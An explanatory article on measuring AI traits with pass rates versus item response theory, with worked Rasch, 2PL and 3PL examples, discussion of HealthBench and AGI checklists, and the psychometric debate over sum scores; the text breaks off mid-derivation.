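# Pass rates and item response theory as measures of AI traits

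## Two ways to turn passes and failures into a score

A benchmark for AI systems is a set of questions, prompts or rubric lines, each of which a model either passes or fails. Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to measure traits such as reasoning ability, truthfulness, and caution with dangerous requests. They nearly always publish a pass rate, which is the fraction of these items that the model passes. Item response theory (IRT) is another method, from psychometrics, the study of measuring mental traits with tests. It describes each item by its own curve and places the test taker on a scale of the trait itself. Designers of school and admissions tests have used IRT for decades, and researchers have applied it to language systems since 2016.

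### The response table and the pass rate

Both methods start with a table that has a row for each AI model, a column for each item, and a 1 (pass) or a 0 (fail) in each cell. Real tables can be very large. One in *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), taken from the HELM benchmark suite, covers 172 AI models and 217,268 questions. The table below has invented entries and only five rows and five columns, so the arithmetic is easy to follow by hand.

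| AI model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Sum score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

The sum score is the number of ones in an AI model's row. Dividing it by the number of items answered gives the pass rate, which most leaderboards call accuracy. When every model answers the same items, the two numbers carry the same information.

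An advantage of the pass rate is that an evaluator can compute it from the row alone. However, B and C both get 0.6 even though B failed item 4 and C failed item 2. Whether that difference matters depends on what the two items are like, which the pass rate doesn't take into account.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, split an evaluation into three steps: selecting the items, scoring each answer, and aggregating the item scores into one number. The pass rate aggregates the scores by taking their mean. IRT can keep the first two steps and change only the last.

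### Response curves

In IRT, the trait is a number on a line, written θ (theta). It is called a latent trait because nobody observes it directly. Each item has a response curve, which gives the probability that an AI model passes the item at each level of θ. For a typical item, the curve is S-shaped and rises from near zero at very low θ to near one at very high θ.

The line has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every trait level and every item difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to set zero by convention. A common choice is the average of the test takers used to set up the scale. Most values then fall between −3 and 3.

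The formula for the curve is called the response model ("model" alone always means an AI model). Most practical applications use one of three response models. In *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, Baker (2001) works through an example of each for a very weak test taker, at θ = −3.

In the Rasch model, items differ only in difficulty:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here P(θ) is the probability of passing at trait level θ, e is the constant (about 2.718), and b is the item's difficulty, the trait level at which the chance of passing is one half. With b = 1 and θ = −3, θ − b is −4, so the probability of passing is 1 / (1 + e^4) = 1 / 55.6, or about 0.02. In log-odds, the formula simplifies to ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b. The unit of this scale is the logit, and raising the trait level by one logit multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.718 on every item.

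The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the curve climbs:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

At θ = b the slope of the curve is a/4. An item with a high value of a separates AI models just below its difficulty from those just above it, while an item with a value near zero barely separates them. Baker labels values from 0.65 to 1.34 moderate and values above 1.70 very high. If b stays at 1 but a is 0.5, the exponent changes from −4 to −2, and the weak test taker's probability is 1 / (1 + e^2) = 0.12. The flatter curve raises the probability for test takers far below the item's difficulty and lowers it for those far above.

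The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) adds c, the chance of passing by guessing:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

For b = 1.5, a = 1.3 and c = 0.2, the logistic part at θ = −3 is 0.0029, so the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0029, or just over 0.20. The curve's floor is c, which might be about 0.25 on a multiple-choice question with four options. The floor also changes the meaning of difficulty, because the chance of passing at θ = b is now (1 + c)/2, which is 0.6 for this item. Setting c to zero turns the 3PL back into the 2PL, and setting a to 1 as well turns it into the Rasch model.

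### Finding theta from a row

Suppose that earlier testing of many other AI models has already supplied the parameters of the five items in the table. (That step is calibration, and it has difficulties of its own when AI models are few.) Let the values be these:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Discrimination a | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

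The score of an AI model is the trait level θ at which its whole row of answers is most likely. The likelihood of the row at a given θ is the product of the probabilities of the five answers the AI model gave. Multiplying the probabilities requires local independence, the assumption that once θ is fixed, passing one item does not change the probability of passing another. For C under the 2PL, the likelihood is 0.017 at θ = 0, 0.080 at θ = 1.49 and 0.030 at θ = 3. No other value of θ gives a higher likelihood than 1.49, so C's score is 1.49.

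There is no need to search blindly. Write x_j for the result on item j (1 or 0), P_j(θ) for the item's response curve and a_j for its discrimination. The logarithm of the likelihood is the sum over items of x_j ln P_j(θ) + (1 − x_j) ln(1 − P_j(θ)). Differentiating with respect to θ leaves the sum of a_j (x_j − P_j(θ)), and at the peak this must be zero. So the estimate is the θ at which

sum of a_j P_j(θ) = sum of a_j x_j

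The right side is the sum of the discriminations of the items the AI model passed. The left side is the expected value of that sum at trait level θ. Because every curve rises with θ, the left side does too, so it can equal the right side at no more than one value of θ. C passed items 1, 3 and 4, so its total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The left side is 3.32 at θ = 1 and 4.53 at θ = 2, and it reaches 4 at θ = 1.49.

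In the Rasch model every a_j equals 1, so the solution to the equation is the θ at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. The estimate does not depend on which items the AI model passed. The table below gives both estimates for all five rows, using the same difficulties throughout.

| AI model | Pass rate | θ, Rasch | Sum of a_j x_j | θ, 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.93 | 4.5 | 1.96 |
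| B | 0.6 | 0.59 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.59 | 4.0 | 1.49 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.59 | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| E | 0.4 | −0.59 | 1.5 | −0.72 |

The Rasch column keeps the order of the pass rates, ties included, and changes only the spacing. The step from 0.4 to 0.6 is 1.18 logits, and the step from 0.6 to 0.8 is 1.34. The 2PL column breaks both ties. It also puts D above B, although D passed two items and B passed three, because item 4's discrimination of 2 is greater than those of items 2 and 3 combined. The discriminations were chosen to produce this reversal, which is only as reliable as those values. If calibration had overestimated item 4's discrimination, ranking D above B would be a mistake that the pass rate avoids.

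Under the 3PL, each item's weight varies with θ. The estimating equation becomes Σ w_j (x_j − P_j(θ)) = 0, where w_j = a_j × (P_j − c_j) / (P_j (1 − c_j)). The fraction multiplying a_j is close to one when the AI model is well above the item's difficulty and close to zero when it is far below, where a pass is probably a lucky guess. For Baker's 3PL item at θ = −3, the fraction is about one seventieth.

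In all three response models, an AI model that passes every item has no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps growing as θ increases. The same is true of one that fails every item, because the likelihood keeps growing as θ decreases. Hofmann and colleagues therefore add a prior, a distribution of plausible trait levels that keeps the estimates from becoming too extreme. The prior has little effect with thousands of items, but with five it would move every number in the θ columns noticeably towards the middle.

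### The true score

The sum score has its own theory, classical test theory, which is older than IRT. In this theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error. The true score is the expected score over hypothetical repetitions of the test, and it need not be the amount of any single trait. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2025) stress in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* that classical test theory does not require the items to measure the same thing.

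People's answers vary when they repeat a test. Truong and Koyejo point out that an AI model often returns the same answers on every run if its sampling temperature is zero, meaning that it picks the most likely next word each time. For such a model, a repetition has to mean something other than running the same test again, most naturally giving it a new set of items of the same kind. An evaluator who reports an error margin on a pass rate has, knowingly or not, chosen what counts as a repetition.

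If a response model holds, the true score is the sum of the passing probabilities P_j(θ). Under the 2PL, an AI model at θ = 0 would have a true score of 0.88 + 0.62 + 0.50 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 2.24 on the five items, or a true pass rate of about 0.45, even though any single run produces a whole number of passes. Every curve rises with θ, so the true score does too. The latent trait and the true score therefore always put AI models in the same order on a fixed set of items.

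At their trait levels as estimated by the 2PL, D has an expected 2.96 passes on these five items and B has 2.60, but D passed two and B passed three. An evaluator who trusts the 2PL would say that D got fewer passes than expected, that B got more, and that their order would probably flip on a rerun with equivalent items. An evaluator who does not trust it has only the observed counts. The two evaluators disagree about how best to estimate from one short row, and a longer row would shrink the disagreement only if the response model were right.

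### Where item response theory came from

Psychologists were plotting S-shaped curves for test questions in the 1920s. According to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, Louis Thurstone in 1925 graphed the share of pupils who answered each question correctly against their school grade, and saw that the slopes differed between questions. Frederic Lord, at Educational Testing Service in the United States, turned such curves into a statistical theory in a 1952 monograph, using the cumulative normal distribution. Allan Birnbaum replaced that distribution with the logistic function, which is easier to work with, in reports for the US Air Force in the late 1950s, and set out the one-, two- and three-parameter versions in 1968.

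Georg Rasch, working independently in Denmark, published his book in 1960. In it he wrote the probability of a correct answer as ξ / (ξ + δ), where ξ is the person's proficiency and δ the item's difficulty, both positive numbers. Substituting ξ = e^θ and δ = e^b gives the familiar logistic form of what is now called the Rasch model. The two traditions later disagreed about what to do when items differ in discrimination, with Lord's followers adding a parameter to the model and Rasch's dropping the items. At a 1992 debate Benjamin Wright, the leading American advocate of Rasch's approach, put its position as "data must fit, else get better data". Clauser and colleagues judge that the one-parameter models became the most popular among testing organizations for practical reasons, namely that they are easy to run and need fewer test takers.

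IRT reached machine learning through language processing. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) described themselves as the first to bring it to that field. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They collected answers from nearly 1,000 people for each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, kept the 124 pairs that fitted a response model, and placed a neural network of the time on the resulting human scales. The network answered 96.5% of the easier "follows from" items correctly, but its θ was −0.133, slightly below the average person's. It answered 78.9% of the harder contradiction items correctly, and its θ on those was 1.777, higher than about 96% of people.

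The high accuracies and average θ values conflict less than they seem to. Lalor and colleagues used larger pools of items to compute the accuracies than to compute the θ values, and each θ compares the network with people on one type of item. High accuracy with an average θ means that the items were easy for people too. The result doesn't show whether two AI models would rank in a different order under the two scores.

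That requires comparing AI models with one another. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) applied IRT to a leaderboard in *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative*. They calibrated 11,873 reading-comprehension questions on the answers of 161 systems, with no human test takers, and ranked the systems by θ. They also allowed negative discrimination, so that questions which better systems tended to fail would stand out as possible labelling errors. More recently, Hofmann and colleagues fitted the 2PL to the results of 102 language models on each of six benchmarks, then used the curves to choose which questions to give a new AI model next.

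Much of this work uses pass rates as the standard for comparison, and none of it makes them obsolete. Anyone who has to report a trait score still needs to know whether choosing between pass rates and item response theory changes how AI models rank, and whether it changes how far apart they are.

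## What a pass rate can be a measure of

An evaluator who reports that an AI model scored 70% on a reasoning benchmark could be making any of three claims. The pool claim is that the model would pass about 70% of the items in some larger pool. The checklist claim is that it meets 70% of a checklist that defines reasoning. The trait claim is that it has a certain amount of reasoning ability, and that this ability is why it passed the items it passed. Each claim requires different evidence, even though the score is calculated the same way.

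### Pool, checklist and trait

The pool claim requires a pool that the evaluator can describe and a random sample from it. Suppose the pool has N items and the AI model's result x_j on each item j is fixed at 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). When every item has the same chance of entering the sample, the expected pass rate in the sample is (1/N) Σ x_j, the pass rate in the whole pool. This holds however the items relate to one another, even if half are arithmetic problems and half are Latin translations. The standard error of a pass rate p on n items from a much larger pool is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a pass rate of 70% has a 95% margin of about 9 points with 100 items and about 3 points with 1,000.

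In practice, the hard part is describing the pool. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,500 Chinese medical cases after discarding candidates on which answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored above 50%. A pass rate on the remaining cases therefore estimates the pass rate on questions that those three models handled badly, not on ordinary clinical questions.

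Psychometricians call a score formative when the items make up the trait, as in the checklist claim, and reflective when the trait causes the responses to the items, as in the trait claim. *From Vision to Validation* (2025), which develops an index of AI adoption in the Gulf states, uses both kinds. It treats the governance environment as formative, because policies, regulations and guidelines together make it up. It treats organizational readiness as reflective, so the survey answers result from how ready an organization is.

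Whoever writes a checklist has to justify its items and weights, usually with expert judgement. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions with expert-written criteria, independent experts reviewed the criteria and agreed on their validity 93.9% of the time. The criteria do not have to correlate with each other. A checklist for caution might include both refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. AI models that do well on one may do badly on the other, and the checklist can still be a sensible definition of good conduct.

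Sijtsma and colleagues note that if one trait drives all the items and every response curve rises with it, the items must correlate positively. A negative correlation between the two kinds of request would therefore mean that no single trait of caution explains both.

| | What the evaluator has to show | Effect of replacing one item with another |
|---|---|---|
| Pool claim | A stated pool and a random sample from it | Only sampling error, if both items come from the pool |
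| Checklist claim | Reasons for the list and for the weights | A new definition of the trait |
| Trait claim | That one trait causes the passes | A gain or loss of precision about the same trait |

Only the trait claim requires a latent trait, because the other claims are only about items. Suppose half the items in a pool test arithmetic and half test Latin. One AI model passes all the arithmetic items and 40% of the Latin items, and another passes 70% of each. Both pass 70% of the pool, so an evaluator who defines scholarship as equal parts arithmetic and Latin can give them the same mark. But to claim that they have the same amount of an underlying ability, the evaluator would have to say which ability that is and show that it produces passes on both kinds of item.

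### HealthBench: points for good answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI models answer in conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a grader decides whether the answer meets each one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring rule. Each criterion is worth from −10 to +10 points, with negative points for undesirable behaviour. The score for a conversation is the points earned, including penalties, divided by the total positive points available. The overall score is the mean over conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

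An invented conversation shows how much this can differ from a plain pass rate. Its criteria are "urges emergency care" (+10), "asks how long the symptoms have lasted" (+4), "uses plain language" (+4) and "recommends an unsafe dose" (−6), so the maximum is 18 points. Avoiding the unsafe dose counts as a pass in the last column.

| Answer | Criteria met | HealthBench score | Plain pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
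| 1 | +10 | 10/18 = 0.56 | 2/4 |
| 2 | +4, +4 | 8/18 = 0.44 | 3/4 |
| 3 | +10, +4, +4, −6 | 12/18 = 0.67 | 3/4 |
| 4 | −6 | −6/18 = −0.33 | 0/4 |

Unlike the plain pass rate, the weights put answer 1 above answer 2. They also put answer 3 on top, although it recommends an unsafe dose. If that seems wrong, the penalty should be larger, but how large is a medical judgement that no statistical analysis of the answers could supply. The average also depends on when negative scores are set to zero. Answers 1 and 4 average 0.11, but setting the negative score to zero before averaging would give 0.28. HealthBench Professional, a later variant, also adjusts each grade for the length of the answer before averaging, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

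The HealthBench score is therefore a checklist within each conversation and an equally weighted average across conversations. The pool claim applies to the average. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) applies the same rule to the benchmark's 610 mental-health conversations, using three AI judges, and calculates error margins by resampling the conversations 1,000 times. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.627 (95% interval 0.606 to 0.647) and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620 (0.598 to 0.641). On a harder subset of 119 conversations, Claude Opus 5 was slightly ahead, 0.415 to 0.408, with wider intervals. These intervals show how much a score would change with a different draw of conversations, but they don't account for doubt about the points.

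HealthBench is harder to defend as a measure of a single trait, such as "medical ability". *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists its seven themes, which include emergency referrals, communication suited to the user's expertise, global health, and seeking context. The criteria cover factual accuracy and, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), whether the answer follows instructions. A designer can put all of these on a checklist without asking whether one ability produces them.

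Every version of the score also assumes that answers are graded correctly. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion, and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of them. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the grades, so differences in strictness were not the main reason. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Fuller, clearer scenarios would therefore help, but probably not much, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

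Zheng and colleagues defined their checklist differently, with 30 equally weighted criteria per case. They report two scores. The first is the share of criteria met. The second is zero for an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria and (s − 9)/21 for one that meets s criteria, where s is at least 10. An answer that meets 15 criteria gets 50% on the first score and 6/21, or 29%, on the second. GPT-5.2, the best of 11 AI models, averaged 52.1% on the first score and 32.9% on the second.

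The threshold of 10 came from physicians, who met an average of 10.19 criteria out of 30 (34%) when they answered 285 of the cases themselves. GPT-5.2 met a larger share. Different graders scored the two, but the AI grader that scored GPT-5.2 was stricter than physicians when both judged the same answers. The physicians probably scored lower because they leave unsaid many things that the rubric rewards, not because they have less clinical skill. The 34% correctly describes how much of the checklist their answers covered, but it is a poor guide to clinical skill, which most readers would take a medical score to measure.

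### The AGI checklist: ten domains, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores this out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. The domains are weighted equally to reward breadth. Weights within a domain are unequal. For example, induction is worth 4 points and planning is worth 1.

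GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their framework as a specification of tasks, which anyone may test by hand, and not as a dataset. So GPT-5's score means that it met 57% of the definition, by weight, and is not an estimate of a pass rate in a pool.

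The choice of domains is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of latent traits, which psychologists developed by factor-analysing more than a century of human test results to find groups of tests on which the same people did well. However, that work concerned people, and it did not produce the ten-point weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory's independent origin from the later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. Whether abilities group together in AI models as they do in people is a separate empirical question.

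In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would earn 9 points for speed, but he doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions should count as generally intelligent. One way to address this is to combine the domains differently. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recomputes the scores with geometric means, in which one very low value sharply lowers the whole result. A zero would make the total zero, so the recalculation replaces zeros with one millionth.

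This method gives about 15% instead of 57% for GPT-5's ten domain totals. Replacing the zero with one thousandth instead of one millionth gives about 31%. All three figures come from the same answers. They differ because they penalize a missing ability by different amounts, and further testing of GPT-5 would not show which penalty is right.

### Borsboom's requirement

According to the Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom, the claim that a score measures a trait can be true or false. Sijtsma and colleagues, including Borsboom, restate his view that a sum score measures an attribute only if the attribute is a common cause of the item responses. The attribute therefore has to exist, and differences in it have to produce differences in the answers. A sum score can be useful or correlate highly with some other score without meeting this condition.

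If an AI model has memorized leaked benchmark questions and passes 70% of them, that pass rate accurately describes its performance on the leaked questions. On Borsboom's account, however, the score does not measure reasoning, because memory caused the passes.

Positive correlations between items don't establish the trait claim either. Larger AI models tend to pass more items of almost every kind, so results on a set of mathematics questions will correlate even if the questions don't measure a specifically mathematical ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on geography or history trivia. If they don't, the evaluator has evidence of general benchmark performance but no reason to call it mathematical ability.

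A program that fits item response curves will also return a value of θ for the pool of arithmetic and Latin, just as it will for a well-designed test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that psychometricians have traditionally read latent variables as causes of the responses, but that many benchmark papers spend no more than a couple of sentences on the trait their benchmark is meant to measure. This makes it hard to say what a θ estimated from such a benchmark measures.

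It is also unclear how literally to take "cause". A single number for each model might account for which of 100 AI models pass which items, even if it doesn't correspond to a single mechanism inside any of them. Someone who accepts this weaker reading can still use θ to describe differences between AI models, but gives up part of what Borsboom requires.

### Does adding up items assume a factor model?

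Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires, which they mostly score by adding up the answers. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, argued that this practice hides a strong assumption. Their argument uses factor models, which resemble IRT but treat item scores as continuous:

x_j = ν_j + λ_j T + ε_j

Here x_j is the score on item j, ν_j a constant, T the latent trait, and ε_j random error. The loading λ_j measures how strongly the item depends on the trait, much like the discrimination parameter in IRT.

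A sum score gives every item the same weight. A factor model does the same if all its loadings are equal and all its errors have the same variance. Psychometricians call this the parallel model, and its scores are a perfect linear transformation of the sum scores. McNeish and Wolf conclude that researchers who add up items are using the parallel model, whether or not they realize it, and should give readers evidence that it fits. Most researchers provide none. In one review that McNeish and Wolf cite, only 3 of 124 newly written questionnaires came with evidence about their internal structure.

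McNeish and Wolf's example uses six scores for each of 301 pupils, from a 1939 dataset. Three are verbal (paragraph comprehension, sentence completion and word definitions) and three are speeded (addition, counting dots, and telling curved letters from straight ones). They fitted one factor and let each score have its own loading. The loadings were 0.82, 0.85 and 0.79 for the verbal scores and 0.17, 0.18 and 0.26 for the speeded ones. The resulting factor scores shared only 76% of their variance with the sum scores. Reliability, the share of the variance in a score that is not random error, was 0.72 for the sum and 0.87 for the optimally weighted score.

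Two pupils had the same sum score of 28, but one had a factor score of 1.43, well above average, and the other had −0.88, well below.

McNeish and Wolf go on to show that the six scores don't form a single dimension, so this case for factor scores is weaker than it looks. The table gives three common measures of how well each factor model reproduces the correlations in the data.

| Factor model | CFI (good: 0.95 or more) | SRMR (good: 0.08 or less) | RMSEA (good: 0.06 or less) |
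|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, equal loadings | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| One factor, free loadings | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Two factors, equal loadings | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Two factors, free loadings | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Neither one-factor model fits, so the R-squared of 0.76 compares two summaries of data that no single number summarizes well. The sum mixes verbal skill and speed, and the factor score is close to a verbal score, despite its more general name. The pupil with the high factor score had 15 points on the verbal tests and 13 on the speeded ones, and the other pupil had 6 and 22. They have different strengths, and the claim that one has much more "cognitive ability" depends on nearly ignoring speed.

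When verbal skill and speed are scored separately, most of the difference between sum and factor scores disappears. The R-squared between them rises to 0.99 for the verbal tests and 0.96 for the speeded ones. Reliability is 0.86 against 0.87 for verbal skill, and 0.64 against 0.66 for speed. McNeish and Wolf still prefer factor scores, because even with an R-squared of 0.96, pupils with the same sum score can have factor scores half a standard deviation apart. That could matter when a cut-off decides who passes. But the example is better evidence against combining two dimensions into one score than against adding up items.

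Widaman and Revelle, in *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*, defend the sum score in the second of two replies. They had rejected the central inference in 2023. That the parallel model reproduces sum scores does not mean that a person who sums must believe the parallel model. In their view it is enough that one factor fits, with whatever loadings, and the loadings then determine how to calculate the reliability of the sum. For standardized scores the formula is

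ω = (Σλ_j)² / [(Σλ_j)² + Σ(1 − λ_j²)]

The three verbal loadings in the two-factor version are 0.83, 0.85 and 0.79. Their sum is 2.47, which squares to 6.10, so ω = 6.10 / (6.10 + 0.96) = 0.86. This is the reliability of a plain sum, and the calculation does not assume equal loadings.

Widaman and Revelle seem to be right about the logic. The trait claim requires some response model with a single trait, but not the parallel model. The pool and checklist claims require no response model. McNeish and Wolf partly concede this in a footnote, granting that a sum looks more like a formative score, but they answer that the two approaches often give the same results in practice. That answer doesn't help with a score like Hendrycks's, which nobody proposes as an estimate of a trait behind the ten domains. Such a score needs a justification for its weights, but not for a factor model.

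Widaman and Revelle also stress that sum scores are comparable across studies, because the weights are always the same. Estimated weights change with the sample, so an old model's score on an AI leaderboard could change because newer models had joined the calibration. Widaman and Revelle add that sum scores held up better across independent samples, at least those of moderate size. This argument favours equal weights under all three claims, although for a checklist any published set of fixed weights would do as well. McNeish answers that researchers can reduce the problem by reusing weights from an earlier validation study.

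### Few assumptions, few conclusions

Sijtsma and colleagues defended sum scores on different grounds in *Psychometrika* in 2024. They accept that a latent trait can justify a sum score, and they rely on a theorem that, under fairly weak conditions, groups with higher sum scores have higher trait levels. This supports the trait claim, but only for the order of the groups. They also rely on classical test theory, which suits the pool and checklist claims because it allows mixed items. Finally, they argue that sum scores are ultimately valuable because they predict events that matter in practice, a use that does not depend on any of the three claims.

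McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, accepts the mathematics but disputes how much it helps. Classical test theory needs few assumptions because it doesn't specify what the score measures. To claim that a sum score measures depression, a researcher needs factor analysis or a similar method, which requires more assumptions. He finds it odd to use a factor model to show that items belong together and then ignore its loadings when scoring. This is like citing the R-squared of one regression in support of another with different coefficients.

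This objection has force only against the claim that a pass rate measures a trait. An evaluator cannot consistently claim both that a pass rate is free of assumptions and that it measures reasoning. But the evaluator doesn't have to weight items by their estimated loadings, because a factor model can also be used to assess an unweighted sum, as it is when calculating ω.

McNeish also notes that the ordering result concerns group averages, so it does not guarantee that a particular person with a higher sum has more of the trait. The result can also fail when items measure several traits or have more than two answer categories. The number of categories matters a good deal in psychology, where one review found that only 4% of studies used two-category items, but it matters less for AI benchmarks with pass-or-fail criteria.

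McNeish's most striking results are about prediction. In a combined analysis of 25 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder, sum scores agreed with the diagnosis for 73% of people, while scores from a more elaborate factor model agreed for 93%. In another study, the total score on a depression questionnaire explained 20% of the variance in suicidal thoughts, while the same items entered separately explained 38%. These results are good reasons not to predict from a plain sum when better predictors are available, but they do not show that a better predictor is a better measure of a trait. McNeish himself says that the factor model does not have to be correct to be used for prediction.

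In a rejoinder, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom come closer to his position. They write that researchers must in many cases show that an IRT model fits before they can use a sum score responsibly, although sum scores can be useful without one. They also make a distinction similar to the one between the pool and trait claims. A school history test has to represent the possible questions on the syllabus, whereas a psychological test has to represent an attribute. Many AI benchmarks are closer to the school test.

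Researchers still disagree about which score to report once a response model fits the data. Sijtsma and colleagues often prefer the unweighted sum, because it is easy to explain and because test takers would reasonably object to weights that nobody had told them about. But test takers who know the weights may prepare for the items that count most, and the weights would then no longer be valid. Similarly, AI developers who knew that one item counted four times as much as another could choose training data to target it, and the item's discrimination might then differ from its calibrated value.

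## What the sum score guarantees: complete information or correct order

Suppose an evaluator makes the trait claim and has found a response model that fits. The sum score could then be a good summary of an AI model's answers in two senses. It could keep all the information the answers contain about the trait, or it could put AI models in the right order on average while losing some of that information. The sum score keeps all the information only under the Rasch model and a few close relatives. For pass/fail items, it gives the right order on average under almost every response model in common use.

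Truong and Koyejo write that computing total scores is justified "only if the Rasch model holds", because under other response models the totals discard information. They are right about the information, but an evaluator who only wants a ranking can use total scores under much weaker assumptions.

### Complete information: the Rasch model

Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient for an unknown quantity if, once the summary is known, the rest of the data adds no information about that quantity. If the sum score is sufficient for θ, then once we know how many items an AI model passed, knowing which items it passed adds no information about its θ.

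The proof for the Rasch model is short. Let o_j = P_j / (1 − P_j) be the odds of passing item j. With local independence, the probability of a row of answers is the product of (1 − P_j) over all the items, times the product of the odds of the items that the AI model passed. In the Rasch model o_j = e^θ × e^(−b_j), so a row with S passes has probability

P(row) = [e^(Sθ) × Π(1 − P_j(θ))] × e^(−Σ x_j b_j)

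The part in square brackets contains θ, but it is the same for every row with S passes, so it cancels when we compare those rows. The last factor depends on which items the AI model passed and does not contain θ, so the comparison does not depend on θ.

The items can differ in difficulty by any amount. Suppose three Rasch items have difficulties −1, 0 and 1. The proof implies that, among AI models that passed exactly one item, 67% passed the easiest, 24% the middle one and 9% the hardest. These percentages are the same for strong and weak AI models, so passing only the hardest item is no more evidence of a high trait level than passing only the easiest. Because the percentages don't depend on θ, an analyst can also estimate the difficulties without first estimating any AI model's trait level.

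The proof fails when items have different discriminations. In the 2PL, o_j = e^(a_j θ) × e^(−a_j b_j), and the bracket contains e^(θ Σ a_j x_j) in place of e^(Sθ), so the sufficient statistic is the weighted total Σ a_j x_j. If every item has the same discrimination a, the weighted total is a × S, and S is still sufficient. If the discriminations differ, two rows with the same S can have different weighted totals, and an evaluator who keeps only S can't tell them apart.

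Suppose three items have b = 0 and discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. Among AI models that pass exactly one of them, 12% of those at θ = −1 pass the third item, compared with 63% of those at θ = 1. The sum score leaves out which item an AI model passed, though here that information helps a great deal in judging the model's trait level.

The proof also fails when models can guess, even if the items have equal discriminations. Very weak AI models pass an easy and a hard multiple-choice question about equally often, because they guess at both, while stronger models pass the easy one more often. The ratio between the two items' odds therefore changes with θ, but the sum is sufficient only if that ratio stays constant.

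The sum score's sufficiency depends on that constant ratio. Sijtsma and colleagues recount how Gerhard Fischer derived the Rasch model from the sufficiency of the sum score, together with local independence, a single trait, and smooth rising curves that run from 0 to 1. If the curves don't have to cover that whole range, a few other response models also qualify. Hessen's *Constant Latent Odds-Ratios Models and the Mantel-Haenszel Null Hypothesis* describes a family of them, defined by constant odds ratios between items, and shows that the sum score is sufficient in all of them. Saying that only the Rasch model makes the sum score sufficient is therefore a slight exaggeration, but it is harmless for most benchmarks.

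### Correct order: three assumptions are enough

The ordering result requires no particular formula for the response curves. Let S be the sum score on a fixed set of pass/fail items, and assume:

- unidimensionality: a single trait θ underlies the answers;
- local independence: once θ is fixed, the answers are independent of one another;
- monotonicity: no response curve ever falls as θ rises.

There is also a technical condition, that every passing probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Then for any two sum scores s < s′, the ratio

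P(S = s′ | θ) / P(S = s | θ)

never falls as θ rises. Statisticians call this a monotone likelihood ratio. It implies stochastic ordering of the trait by the sum score: for every trait level t,

P(θ ≥ t | S = s) never falls as s rises.

So if we group AI models by sum score and pick any trait level, the share of models above that level is at least as large in a higher-scoring group as in a lower-scoring one. The groups' average trait levels follow the same order. Both results hold for any distribution of trait levels among the models.

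The 2PL and the 3PL both meet these conditions as long as every discrimination is positive. Their curves differ in steepness and may cross, and 3PL curves start from a floor above zero, but each curve rises with θ, which is the only condition the theorem places on their shape.

A small case shows why the theorem works. With three items, the probability of two passes divided by the probability of one pass is

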